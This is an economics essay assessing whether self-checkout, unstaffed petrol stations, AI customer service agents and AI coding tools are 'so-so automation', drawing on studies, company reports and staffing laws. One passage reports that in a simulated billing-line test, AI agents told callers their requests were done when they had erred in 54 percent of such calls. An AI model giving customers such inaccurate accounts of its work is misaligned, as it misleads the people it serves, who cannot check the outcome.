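Even with this correction, drivers may have lost less than the stations gained. Drivers at full-service stations wait in the car while the attendant works, so filling the tank themselves takes more effort but mostly uses time they would have spent waiting. Oi thought that the burden on drivers was probably quite small except in bad weather, and that self-service had clearly brought "real efficiency gains". Filling up took less time, and self-service stations sold more fuel per pump. Basker and colleagues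 add that an attendant may stand idle between cars, whereas drivers who do the work are there only when they have a car to fill.

Drivers who pumped their own petrol also paid less. In 1982, self-service petrol was about 7 percent cheaper than full-service, or roughly 11 cents a gallon in 1992 dollars. On a typical purchase of 10.5 gallons, the driver saved about $1.15, while the station, by the study's estimates, saved only about 19 cents in wages. Basker and colleagues think stations that offered both services were charging extra to drivers who wanted to stay in the car and cared little about the price. This pricing didn't last, because full-service stations had nearly disappeared by 1992.

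Employment at places selling petrol rose from about 721,000 in 1977 to 817,000 in 1992. Stations needed fewer people at the pumps, but they stayed open longer and added convenience stores that needed cashiers. Basker and colleagues believe self-service helped create this new kind of business. Some of the growth might have happened anyway, and an attendant who lost work in 1980 did not necessarily get one of the new jobs.

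### Prices at stations without staff

Dutch drivers were already filling their own cars when a company called Tango opened the country's first unstaffed petrol station in 2000. A machine at the pump takes the payment, so there is no cashier. This is closer to true automation than the switch to self-service was, because using a card machine adds little work for the driver. It may even save time, since the driver no longer has to walk to the shop and perhaps wait in line.

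Soetevent and Bruzikas (2017), in *The Impact of Process Innovation on Prices*, measured how prices changed when existing stations removed their staff. They used more than 3.5 million daily prices from 2,973 stations, recorded between October 2005 and April 2011 when drivers of leased cars bought fuel. They compared stations before and after the change with similar stations that kept their staff, which removes the effect of changes in the oil price.

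Prices fell by 1.0 to 2.1 percent within a week and stayed lower. A driver filling a 40-litre tank saved about €0.60 to €1.24. Most of the price of petrol is fuel and tax, so this cut could be a much larger share of the station's own costs. Soetevent and Bruzikas found no significant fall in prices at neighbouring stations.

The Dutch result is good evidence that customers can share in the savings. It counts against the view of Mathieu Lajante, the marketing researcher whose work Ulrich describes, that such technology rarely lowers prices. But Lajante was writing mainly about groceries, and competition may work better for petrol, which is the same everywhere and has its price on a large sign. The Dutch study also doesn't measure how much the stations saved, so it can't show what share of the saving reached drivers. Some stations closed a small shop at the same time, which made them less useful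 to customers who bought food there.

### Fewer cashiers, or different work?

Moradi and colleagues cite an industry estimate that 96 percent of American grocery stores have self-checkout and that it handles 29 percent of grocery transactions. Good estimates of how many jobs it has displaced are much harder to find.

One of the few studies with staffing records comes from South Korea. In *From Human Cashiers to Machine*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues followed 20 of an office-supplies retailer's shops from January 2021 to May 2023. Three installed self-checkouts, at different times, and 17 did not.

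| After self-checkout arrived | Change relative to other shops |
|---|---|
| Transactions at staffed tills | −15.9% |
| Average value of those transactions | +7.4% |
| Number of cashiers | −4.1% |
| Transactions per cashier | −9.9% |

The average shop had 2.6 cashiers a day, so a fall of 4.1 percent is about a tenth of one cashier. Even this small effect is uncertain, because it disappeared when Kim and colleagues compared the three shops with only the most similar shops that had no machines. The retailer clearly moved much more work away from its cashiers than it saved in staff, at least at first.

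Kim and colleagues describe the fall in transactions per cashier as lower labour productivity, but the cashiers did not necessarily work more slowly, because customers took small purchases to the machines and large ones to the tills. Allowing for the larger purchases, sales per cashier fell by only about 2.5 percent. The measure also leaves out everything customers bought at the machines, so productivity for the whole shop might have risen. Only three shops used the machines, so the study is better evidence of how customers chose between checkouts than of what happens to jobs in general.

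Automation had a much better effect on cashiers' productivity in a Singapore supermarket chain. The chain automated only payment, so cashiers still scanned and packed the shopping before sending customers to a machine to pay. The government had tightened its limits on foreign workers, and the chain wanted to attract local people to the job and get more done with the staff it had.

Gong and Png (2022), in *Automation Enables Specialization*, ran a field experiment at four of the chain's stores that had both kinds of counter. Managers moved cashiers between the counters daily for 38 days, so the same cashier could be compared at both. The final data covered 38 cashiers and more than 152,000 transactions.

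Cashiers scanned 10.9 percent faster when they did not have to take payment. Gong and Png attribute this to the effort of switching between the two tasks. At ordinary counters, a cashier who scanned 1 percent faster took about 0.66 percent longer to handle payment, which suggests that the tasks competed for the same attention. The slowest cashiers gained the most from no longer taking payment.

The number of customers served per hour at each counter rose by about 21 percent. Some of this gain came from faster scanning and some from having customers pay at a machine. Cashiers had spent an average of only 7.6 seconds on each payment, so a customer who needed half a minute at the machine would have spent more time than the cashier saved. Gong and Png didn't measure how long customers spent at the machines. Some older shoppers liked them because they could pour in a handful of coins without holding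 up a cashier.

The experiment shows that a machine that takes over part of a job can make a person better at the rest of it. A simple count of displaced tasks would not include this gain, which depends on what work remains. Scanning without interruption is easier than scanning and taking payment, but watching a row of self-checkouts can be harder than running a till.

Moradi and colleagues interviewed 22 current and former American cashiers about working with self-checkout. They had to help several customers at once rather than one at a time, usually because something had gone wrong. They checked identification, removed items that customers had scanned by mistake, and dealt with false alarms from the scales. The work at the ordinary tills became heavier because customers with small baskets had moved to the machines, leaving those with full trolleys. Some cashiers still preferred self-checkout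 duty because it was less tiring or gave them breaks between rushes.

The interviews also show how displacement can happen without a layoff. The manager of a small shop on a military base asked for someone to replace an employee who had retired, and instead got a self-checkout machine, which the general manager jokingly called the "third employee". At another shop, the budget for cashiers fell after the machines arrived, but nobody lost hours, because the shop had never been able to fill all its positions. These are individual cases, and Moradi and colleagues spoke almost entirely to people who still worked as cashiers, so they would have missed many who had lost their jobs.

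A larger survey suggests that some shops cut staff too far. *Please Wait, Help is on the Way* (Eom and Schneider, 2024) reports answers from more than 14,000 workers at large American service companies. Among those whose workplace had self-checkout, 29 percent said there were always too few staff to get all the work done, compared with 23 percent of those whose workplace did not. Workers with self-checkout were also 12 percent more likely to say that customers often or always bullied them.

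These comparisons account for differences in workers' pay, age, hours and other characteristics, but they don't show that the machines caused the staff shortages, because a company that can't find enough staff has more reason to install self-checkout. But if the machines did cause shortages, part of the apparent saving came from worse service, with shelves staying empty for longer or customers having to wait for help.

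### When shoppers prefer the machine

Cashiers are usually faster than customers. *Does automation reduce stigma?* (Cardinali, Lusher and colleagues, 2025) studied a supermarket chain around Washington, D.C., as it introduced self-checkout between 2008 and 2011. Transactions with a cashier were on average 100 seconds shorter, according to the University of Illinois' *Consumers prefer self-checkout when buying stigmatized products, study shows*. At $12 an hour, 100 seconds is worth 33 cents, more than the 20 cents in the supermarket example. But transaction time doesn't include time in the queue, and shoppers may have become quicker since 2011.

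Customers can have good reasons to accept a slower checkout, such as privacy. In this study they bought 19 percent of all items at the machines, but 42 percent of condoms and 43 percent of pregnancy tests. From these choices, Cardinali and colleagues estimate that shoppers buying embarrassing products would accept an additional 8.5 cents' worth of time, or about 25 seconds at $12 an hour, in exchange for privacy. This benefit applies to few purchases and makes up for only a quarter of the average delay.

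Privacy may also change what people buy. *Does automation reduce stigma?* gives a positive but imprecise estimate of self-checkout's effect on total sales of embarrassing products. An earlier working paper, *What Do You Buy When No One's Watching?*, used a natural experiment in which two shops of a grocery chain introduced self-checkout. Sales of stigmatized products, including sweets, rose by 10 to 15 percent, after allowing for sales of ordinary products and sales at other shops. A calculation that included only cashiers' wages and customers' time would omit this kind of benefit.

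Shoppers tended to prefer a cashier for other products, such as fresh produce, flowers and large bags of dog food, who could look up the code or help with the lifting. Rebecca Taylor, one of the paper's authors, told the University of Illinois that customers benefit from having both options and would not be better off if shops switched entirely to self-checkout.

Some newer machines automate scanning, so customers don't have to do it either. At the clothing chain Uniqlo, shoppers put their purchases down and the checkout reads radio tags in the clothes. Amazon has tried to remove the checkout altogether with cameras that track what people take from the shelves. Moradi and colleagues cite a news report that about 1,000 workers in India had to review around 70 percent of these purchases in 2022. Amazon denied it and said the workers were labelling data to train the system. If the report was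 right, much of the work had moved from cashiers to workers customers never saw.

### Theft and mistakes

Customers have less training than cashiers and less reason to get everything right. They may scan the wrong kind of lemons, forget the water under the trolley, or put a steak in the bag without scanning it. One cashier told Moradi and colleagues that thieves worked in pairs, one setting off an alarm to distract the attendant while the other left without paying.

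Even small losses of this kind can erase the savings from a mediocre machine. If the supermarket's 200 customers each spend $40, sales are $8,000 an hour. The $76 machines save $4 an hour, so they stop paying for themselves if additional theft and mistakes reach 0.05 percent of sales, which could be a single unscanned item an hour. The $30 machines would still pay for themselves until the extra losses passed about 0.6 percent.

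Theft lowers the economy's output by less than the shop loses. A stolen steak still gets eaten, so the shop's loss is mostly a transfer to the thief, either from the shop's owners or from honest customers who pay higher prices. But the resources spent on guards, cameras, security tags and false alarms are a real loss, because they produce nothing that customers want. So is the time that honest customers spend waiting while an attendant checks their bags.

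Target, Walmart and Dollar General have all reduced self-checkout at some of their shops. Moradi and colleagues report that retailers often cited theft and losses, while Eom and Schneider report that they mainly cited customer satisfaction. Neither explanation comes with a measured rate of loss. Still, the decisions show that self-checkout doesn't always save the firm money, even in accounts that leave out the customer's time.

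The evidence for calling self-checkout so-so automation is therefore incomplete. No study described here measures all of the following in the same shops: the machines' cost, the wages they save, the time customers spend queuing and checking out, and the losses from theft. Self-checkout probably saves too little to justify a long extra wait, but a machine that shortens the queue at busy times could be very worthwhile. Whether self-checkout is worthwhile may well differ between two branches of the same supermarket.

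### Laws that require staff

New Jersey banned self-service petrol in 1949 and Oregon in 1951, and both bans were still in force in 2017. According to Basker and colleagues, supporters usually argued that such bans protected jobs and public safety.

The bans on self-service preserved attendants' work. Between 1979 and 1992, the proportion of petrol station workers who described themselves as attendants fell from 46 to 27 percent across the United States. In New Jersey and Oregon it rose from 43 to 60 percent, although the sample there was small. The study's estimates imply that full service added about 2 cents per gallon in wages, in 1992 dollars. Drivers could stay in the car but had to wait for an attendant.

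Four Spanish regions have required every petrol station to have at least one employee present while open. Soetevent and Bruzikas report that employers, unions and consumers campaigned together for the rules, citing safety, jobs and access for people with disabilities. If Spanish stations without staff would have cut prices as much as Dutch ones did, the rules meant drivers paid 1 or 2 percent more for fuel at the stations that would otherwise have been unstaffed. A driver who can't reach the pump from a wheelchair might reasonably think the extra was worth paying.

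Similar laws now apply to some supermarkets. In September 2025, Long Beach in California began requiring one employee for every three self-checkout stations in large grocery and drug stores. *From Long Beach to Providence* (Rosenquist and Stilley, 2026) describes this ordinance and similar ones in two other Californian cities, Costa Mesa and Santa Ana. All three limit self-checkout to about 15 items and require at least one staffed till. The grocery workers' union has led the campaign for these laws.

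In June 2026, Rhode Island became the first state to set a staffing ratio for self-checkout (Moran, *Rhode Island becomes first state to mandate staffing ratio for self-checkout*, 2026). From January 1, 2027, its grocery stores must have one staffed till for every three self-checkout stations, except between 8 p.m. and 8 a.m. and during emergencies and severe weather. A first violation brings only a warning, and later fines cannot exceed $500 a day. California's penalties are much heavier, at up to $1,000 per employee per day.

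If such a rule made the supermarket in the example add one attendant at $20 an hour, the $76 machines would cost $96 in total. They replace cashiers who cost $80, so the shop would save money by going back to ten cashiers. The $30 machines would cost $50 and still save $30. A staffing rule therefore discourages mediocre machines much more than good ones. However, it also reduces the saving from a good machine by $20, unless the attendant prevents enough theft or helps enough customers to be worth the wage.

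A shop can also meet a staffing ratio by closing machines instead of hiring people. The law then creates no jobs, and customers may have to wait longer. *Why self-checkout lanes have been closing* (Donegan, 2026), an early report on reactions to the law, says that lanes in Long Beach had been closing by August 2026. The closures alone don't show whether shops hired more cashiers to replace the machines.

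Long Beach gave public safety and theft as its reasons, according to the law firm Seyfarth (2025). Retail Insight Network links the ordinance to a 16 percent rise in petty theft between 2023 and 2024, but this figure does not show how much theft happened at self-checkouts. To judge the law, the city would need to compare theft, staffing, prices and waiting times with those at similar shops elsewhere. Costa Mesa's council will review the effects of its own ordinance in 2027, according to the city's *Self-Checkout Ordinance* (2026).

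## Is AI customer service an example?

AI customer service can be so-so automation, but it fits the description less well than the phone menus economists first had in mind. When an AI agent actually solves a customer's problem, the conversation costs so little that it saves most of what a human agent would have been paid. Good figures on how often AI agents solve the problem are scarce, and some of the usual measures, such as customer satisfaction, can miss many failures.

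### From phone menus to AI agents

A phone menu plays recorded options, and the caller presses a key or says a word to choose one. Each choice leads to another recording, a simple automatic answer such as an account balance, or a queue to speak to staff. Callers have to work out which option matches their problem, which a switchboard operator once did for them.

MIT Sloan listed automated phone service beside self-checkout as an example of so-so technology. Dizikes quotes Acemoglu as saying that "nobody likes it when the airline they're calling puts them through automated menus". Both are illustrations rather than measurements. An automated menu may be very productive when it reads out a bank balance at midnight, but it isn't when it only delays a caller who needs a person.

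An AI agent built on a language model can hold a conversation and also change the firm's records. *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents on the billing line of an imaginary electricity company. The agent first asks for the caller's account number, full name and one further detail, such as a postal code. The software blocks access to the account until these match the account records. The agent can then use small programs, called tools, to look up a bill, take a payment or set up instalments. If a caller wants paperless billing, the agent checks the current setting, reads the email address aloud, waits for the caller to confirm it, and makes the change. It can transfer the caller to a person at any point.

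The fourteen systems in the test completed between 17 and 45 percent of calls. Meyer and colleagues deliberately chose hard calls. Nearly all the callers made three or four requests, some were angry, and many had noise in the background. With a television playing nearby, completion fell to 9 percent, partly because agents responded to the broadcast. The agent that Meyer and colleagues used to develop the test completed 94 of 112 single requests. The test is therefore a better guide to what goes wrong than to how often ordinary calls fail. Meyer and colleagues work for Veris AI, whose platform ran the simulations.

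Another AI played the callers and judged that its request had been met in 2,072 calls, but the agent had made a mistake in 54 percent of them. A caller who hears "your payment is recorded" can't see whether it was. If real customers miss even some of these errors, they will rate failed calls highly and may not notice the mistake until the next bill.

### What it costs to solve a problem

The three best systems in the test cost about 20 cents a call, not counting telephone and hosting charges. Suppose a call handled by a person costs a firm $5, and the AI takes every call first, with staff handling the ones it can't solve. Each failed conversation wastes five minutes of the customer's time, worth $1 at the $12 an hour used for the self-checkout.

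| Problems the AI solves | Firm's cost per problem | Firm's saving | Customers' wasted time | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $4.70 | $0.30 | $0.90 | −$0.60 |
| 30% | $3.70 | $1.30 | $0.70 | +$0.60 |
| 80% | $1.20 | $3.80 | $0.20 | +$3.60 |

The firm saves money if the AI solves more than 4 percent of problems, but the firm and its customers gain overall only if it solves more than 20 percent. An AI that solves 10 percent is worse than so-so automation because it leaves them worse off overall, but the firm still has good reason to keep it because it saves money.

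When the AI solves 30 percent of problems, it takes over work that cost $1.50 per customer and saves the firm $1.30, or 87 percent of that cost. Acemoglu and Restrepo usually assume that robots save 30 percent. The calculation leaves out one benefit of the AI, the time customers save by skipping the queue, and one drawback, the customers who give up without a solution.

Supervision can cancel most of this saving. If the firm also has to pay someone $1 to watch each AI conversation, the AI that solves 30 percent of problems saves only 30 cents per customer. This saving is a fifth of the pay for the work the AI took over, and less than the 70 cents that customers lose.

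### Assistants for human staff

Many firms use AI to help their staff answer customers, instead of having it answer customers directly. The best-known study of this is by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025), who used data from about 5,000 agents at one firm. Most of the agents' work was technical support for businesses. The firm introduced a chat assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who already had it with agents who didn't. The assistant, based on a GPT language model, suggested what to write, and the agent stayed in charge of the conversation.

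Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more issues an hour on average, and the least experienced gained the most, as The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) also notes. The assistant seems to have passed the best agents' habits on to the others. Average customer satisfaction and resolution rates changed little, so the agents don't appear to have sped up by doing worse work.

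If an agent costs $20 an hour, 15 percent more output is worth $3 an hour, so the AI assistant would have to cost about that much to cancel the gain. If the number of issues is fixed, the firm could also resolve them with 13 percent fewer hours of work, so a tool that helps each agent can still reduce the number of agents.

Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, got much less from a similar tool. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial from early 2024 with 5,940 agents, all in their first year, who handled returns, refunds and other order problems. The tool diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution, which agents could send, edit or ignore.

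| | Effect of having the assistant | Estimated effect of using it in every chat |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Length of the whole chat | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Customer rating, out of five | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Repeat contact within three days | No clear change | No clear change |

A saving of 1.1 percent is about five seconds in a chat of nearly eight minutes. Agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of chats, and the assistant mainly helped at the start. Alibaba's agents also follow fairly standard procedures, which probably leaves less know-how to pass on than in technical support. The trial's results aren't directly comparable with the 15 percent because it measured time per chat, not problems solved per hour of paid work, and agents handle several chats at once.

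The agents whom customers had rated highest before the trial got lower ratings with the assistant, and more of their customers came back with the same problem. Ni and colleagues found that these agents spent longer away in other chats, which suggests that the assistant disrupted a way of working that already suited them.

### When the AI answers the customer

In August 2024 Alibaba tried an AI agent that dealt with customers directly. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the agent with 647 workers and about 680,000 chats. Software picked out standard problems, which made up about 6 percent of chats. For roughly half the workers, the AI answered these customers while the worker supervised it and carried on with other chats.

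A monitoring program handed the chat to the worker if the problem was too hard for the AI or the customer seemed frustrated. Workers could also step in sooner on their own judgment. The table compares each group of chats with similar ones that a person handled from start to finish.

| What happened | Share of AI's chats | Length of chat | Repeat contact within seven days | Rating, out of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
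| AI finished the chat | 35% | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.86 |
| Handed over because the problem was too hard | 44% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Worker stepped in | 12% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Handed over because the customer was frustrated | 9% | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |

The comparisons in the first row probably overstate the AI's performance, because easy problems are more likely to stay with it. The comparison for all standard problems is more reliable because workers were randomly assigned. In that comparison, chats were 16.8 percent shorter, customers came back no more often than before, and ratings fell by 0.41 points.

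Timing seems to explain much of the difference between handovers. The program usually detected a customer's frustration late in the chat. Workers who then took over replied more slowly, wrote fewer messages and offered fewer solutions than after other handovers. Wang and colleagues think the workers saw little chance of rescuing the conversation. In these cases, the customer wastes time with the AI and then gets less help from the worker.

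The workers' other chats became 1.8 percent shorter and their ratings rose by 0.09 points, because workers with fewer customers to type to could pay more attention to each. Weighted by the number of chats, this reduction accounts for more than half of the 3.2 percent total time saving. Similarly, *Customer Service Operations* (2026), a theoretical study of chatbots as the first point of contact, predicts that adding a chatbot may leave staffing unchanged and make it worthwhile for staff to give better service.

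It is hard to say whether Alibaba's AI agent counts as so-so automation. It finished about 2 percent of its supervisors' chats without help, so it took over some work. But Alibaba paid workers for each standard chat whether they or the AI had handled it, so shorter chats didn't directly lower its wage bill. The trial also didn't measure the cost of running the AI. Human service was a low standard for comparison, since 43 percent of all chats led to another contact about the same problem within a week.

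Alibaba gave all its workers the assistant, and later the AI agent, the day after each trial ended. The company clearly thought both were worth using, although it can hardly have had time to study the full results. Both trials took place in early or mid-2024, and current models are much more capable.

### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, reported in 2024 that its AI assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's service chats. According to the announcement in FF News, *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, satisfied customers as well as human agents did, and cut repeat inquiries by 25 percent. Customers resolved their problems in under two minutes instead of eleven.

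The figure of 700 agents is plausible. Each agent would have had to finish about 20 conversations an hour. At eleven minutes per conversation, that means handling nearly four at once, compared with about three for Alibaba's workers. But a conversation can end without solving the customer's problem, and part of the eleven minutes may have been waiting time.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had put too much weight on cost, resulting in "lower quality". Klarna left the AI assistant's work with the assistant and changed which people did the rest, though many took his remarks as a retreat from AI. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company still wasn't replacing employees who left, apart from hiring freelance service agents. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that Siemiatkowski promised customers could always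 reach a person and hoped flexible remote staff would eventually replace the few thousand agents Klarna used through outside contractors.

Siemiatkowski also complained that outsourced agents had known little about the product and followed rigid templates, according to CX Today's *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*. An AI can match such service without being very good. By November 2025, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, as GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025) reports. That is about $70,000 per agent if the savings came in one year, or half as much over two. This is a large saving unless the assistant itself was very expensive. Whether productivity rose as much depends on how far quality fell, which Klarna's public statements don't quantify.

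In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would eliminate 45 customer service jobs because a new AI "voice bot" was reducing calls, by 2,000 a week according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*. The staff's union, the Finance Sector Union, said that calls were rising. Its *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* described managers offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August, after the union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, the bank reversed the cuts. It told Information Age that its decision had been wrong and offered the staff their jobs back or a move to another role.

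Even the bank's own number would not have justified the cuts by itself. If a call takes ten minutes, 2,000 calls are about 333 hours of work, or nine full-time jobs. To fill 45 jobs, each call would have had to take 50 minutes. The bank may have counted other savings too, but it admitted that it hadn't fully considered the needs of the business, which suggests it misjudged staffing. The voice bot may still have been useful, since it could have answered 2,000 calls while the total rose for other reasons.

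### Are call centre jobs disappearing?

Call centres employ slightly fewer people worldwide than they did before AI agents became common. In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, the workforce data firm Revelio Labs puts employment 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. In the firm's quarterly data since 2009, employment fell year over year only in the last eight quarters.

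The decline began in rich countries, at about the time AI chatbots spread. In middle-income countries, call centre jobs grew in step with other office jobs until ChatGPT launched, then stalled or fell while the others kept growing. This makes a general downturn in office work an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out causes specific to call centres, such as better websites or a drop in calls after the pandemic.

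Revelio Labs finds that half of the workers who leave these call centres for other jobs go to other customer service, sales or office roles, usually for less pay. Only about 11 percent move into technical support, customer success or software and data, where typical pay rises by 7 to 13 percent.

The Philippines, one of the industry's main centres, is still adding jobs. Quiambao (2026), in *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion*, reports that contact centres and business process firms employed 1.62 million full-time workers in 2024 and 1.68 million in 2025. The industry's association expects about 1.73 million in 2026 and partly credits AI for the growth. These figures don't contradict a falling world total, since one country can add jobs while others lose them, and the Philippine count covers back-office work as well as calls.

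AI might even help the Philippines take work from richer countries. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that labour becomes easier to trade across borders when language barriers fall. Fortune compares this to research showing that automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5 percent. A job that moves from Ohio to Manila for this reason disappears from American employment figures even though it hasn't been automated.

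Growth in the Philippines is slowing, however. Ammachchi (2026) reports in *The Philippine Paradox* that the wider outsourcing industry, which employed 1.9 million people in 2025, has cut its 2028 employment target from 2.5 million to between 1.85 and 2.14 million. The Straits Times points out that the old target was very ambitious, and that proposed American limits on offshoring may also discourage hiring. Some workers counted in these totals may have no work, because Philippine employers can put staff on unpaid "floating status" for up to six months without dismissing them. One company allegedly did this to at least 1,500 people.

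The industry expects revenue to grow by 5.3 percent in 2026 and employment by 3.6 percent. Revenue per worker would rise by less than 2 percent, before adjusting for inflation. This is far below the 15 percent gain with the support assistant, although competition may have led companies to pass some of the gains on to foreign clients through lower prices.

Revelio Labs reports that the chief executive of TaskUs, an outsourcing company, thinks AI agents could bring much larger savings, cutting the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 percent. If quality did not fall, a saving of that size would not be so-so automation, but the forecast comes from a company that sells support services.

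### The right to reach a person

Some governments now limit how far a firm can rely on AI to answer customers. California's Right to Human Customer Service Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *California Gives Customers the Right to a Human Agent* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the act covers businesses with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that offer Californians a customer service chatbot, by phone or online. If a customer asks for a person, the firm has to try to provide one within 15 minutes or book a call back within one business day. The firm also must not present the chatbot as human.

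New European Union rules give shoppers a right to ask for human help instead of a chatbot, according to Wilson's *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot*. While other American states are passing similar laws, the consumer advocate Elliott (2026), in *Every customer should have the right to reach a human*, criticises Washington for leaving some customers without this protection.

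These rules should help most where the AI is poor. In the earlier example, an AI that solves 10 percent of problems costs the firm and its customers, taken together, 60 cents more per call than a person would, so they gain when a customer skips it. If the AI solves 80 percent, they lose $3.60 when a customer skips it. Customers know from experience how well the AI works, and fewer will ask for a person if it usually solves their problem.

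Unlike the staffing rules for self-checkouts, the Californian law doesn't specify how many employees a firm must have. A firm can use call-backs to move work to quieter hours, so it may need few additional staff. But if a firm has cut too many staff to handle its AI's failures, it will have to hire again or improve the AI.

### Applying the two-part test

So-so automation has to take over people's work and also produce little gain.

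| Use | Did workers lose tasks? | Productivity | So-so? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone menus | Yes | Not measured | Probably, in many cases |
| Assistant for technical support | Only parts of tasks | 15% more issues resolved an hour, before software costs | No |
| Alibaba's assistant | Only parts of tasks | Chats 1.1% shorter, higher ratings | No, but the gain is small |
| Alibaba's AI agent in 2024 | Yes, in a few chats | All chats 3.2% shorter, lower ratings where AI answered | Possibly |
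| Klarna's assistant | Yes | Large saving by its own count, quality disputed | Probably not |
| Commonwealth Bank's voice bot | Some calls, but the 45 jobs stayed | Not measured | Unclear |

The verdicts on AI that replaces staff are tentative because no deployment here has a published cost per solved problem. *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a randomised comparison of an AI sales agent with human chat staff, offers a sensible way to count costs. It counts computing and monitoring for the AI, and for staff it divides their full hourly cost by the number of conversations they handle in an hour. A service trial would also have to include staff time spent on handovers and customers' time in the queue.

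The trial would then need to check whether the customer's problem was solved. Repeat contacts are better evidence than ratings, but customers who give up also stop contacting the company, so their problems would appear solved. Researchers could check customers' accounts to see whether the refund arrived or the bill was corrected, and they would have to do the same for customers who spoke to a person.

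## Has AI raised productivity where firms use it?

AI has raised productivity in some kinds of work, most clearly programming. But at the start of 2026, about nine in ten executives still saw no effect on output per worker at their firms. American labour productivity has grown quickly since then, and economists disagree about how much of that growth comes from AI.

These findings are compatible because a large gain on one task can be a small gain for the economy. A tool may triple the speed of a task, but that task may be a small part of making the product, only some of a firm's staff may do it, and the firms that use the tool heavily may be a small part of the economy.

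### Twice as many code changes

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It measured output in pull requests, which are sets of code changes that developers submit for review before they go into the product.

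The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after taking up AI tools, relative to coworkers whose use of AI didn't change in the same months. Their main estimate is a gain of 46 percent. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with developers who hadn't yet adopted, give about 14 and 18 percent, and neither figure is clearly different from zero. The researchers think those methods understate a gain that grows as developers use the tools more.

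The developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller changes to meet the public target, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain, and the company didn't have to reverse a larger share of changes afterwards. These checks don't measure what the additional code was worth.

Monthly spending on Claude Code, the main tool, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, which was still little compared with the cost of a developer. If a developer costs $15,000 a month in pay and benefits, AI spending at the April level adds about 6 percent to costs. If a pull request is a fair unit of output, a 46 percent gain in pull requests then raises output relative to all inputs by about 38 percent, and a 14 percent gain raises it by about 8 percent. Only the 8 percent gain is close to what a so-so technology would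 produce.

He and his colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for the industry, because the company was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on its use. The gain was 44 percent in code projects started since 2022, but in older projects it was 12 percent and not clearly above zero. Many banks and insurers depend on software written long before 2022.

### Why more code doesn't mean as many more products

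In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, which suggests the next lines; agents that write code alongside the developer; and agents that complete a task on their own. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all three.

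| Measure | Output after adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 times |

Developers may adopt AI just as they start a busy project, so Demirer and colleagues checked that adopters weren't speeding up before they adopted it, and that other kinds of coding tool didn't produce the same pattern. Randomised trials of early autocomplete tools also found a gain. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined experiments at three companies, covering 4,867 developers in total, and estimated that those with the tool completed 26 percent more tasks, with a wide margin of error.

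Besides writing code, people developing software have to decide what to build, check that the code works, fit it into the rest of the product and launch it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of people reviewing them rose by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The company coped largely by having AI do the reviewing. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 percent.

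Demirer and colleagues describe each stage of production as a combination of what comes from the stage before and new human effort. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.25, which means that more of one is a very poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version with a single stage, finished software, *Y*, depends on code, *C*, and human effort, *H*:

$$Y=\left[\tfrac12\,C^{-3}+\tfrac12\,H^{-3}\right]^{-\frac13}$$

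The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity, and the weights of one half are based on the assumption that code and human effort matter equally at the start, when both equal 1. If AI doubles the amount of code and people do no more than before, finished software increases by 21 percent. With 2.8 times as much code, it increases by 24 percent, and with unlimited code, by only 26 percent. If human effort at the later stage doubled along with the code, finished software would double.

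The same formula shows how a small gain can grow. Once AI can review and test code reliably, the large amount of code it already writes becomes much more useful. The size of the gain depends on which stage people still have to do, and the company's switch to automated review suggests that this stage can change within months.

Released software may also go unused. Demirer and colleagues studied new products on the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps has risen in most of these marketplaces since mid-2025, but the total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of them. A growing share of apps never reach even a modest audience. The data don't show whether many of the additional apps are poor or whether good ones take time to find customers.

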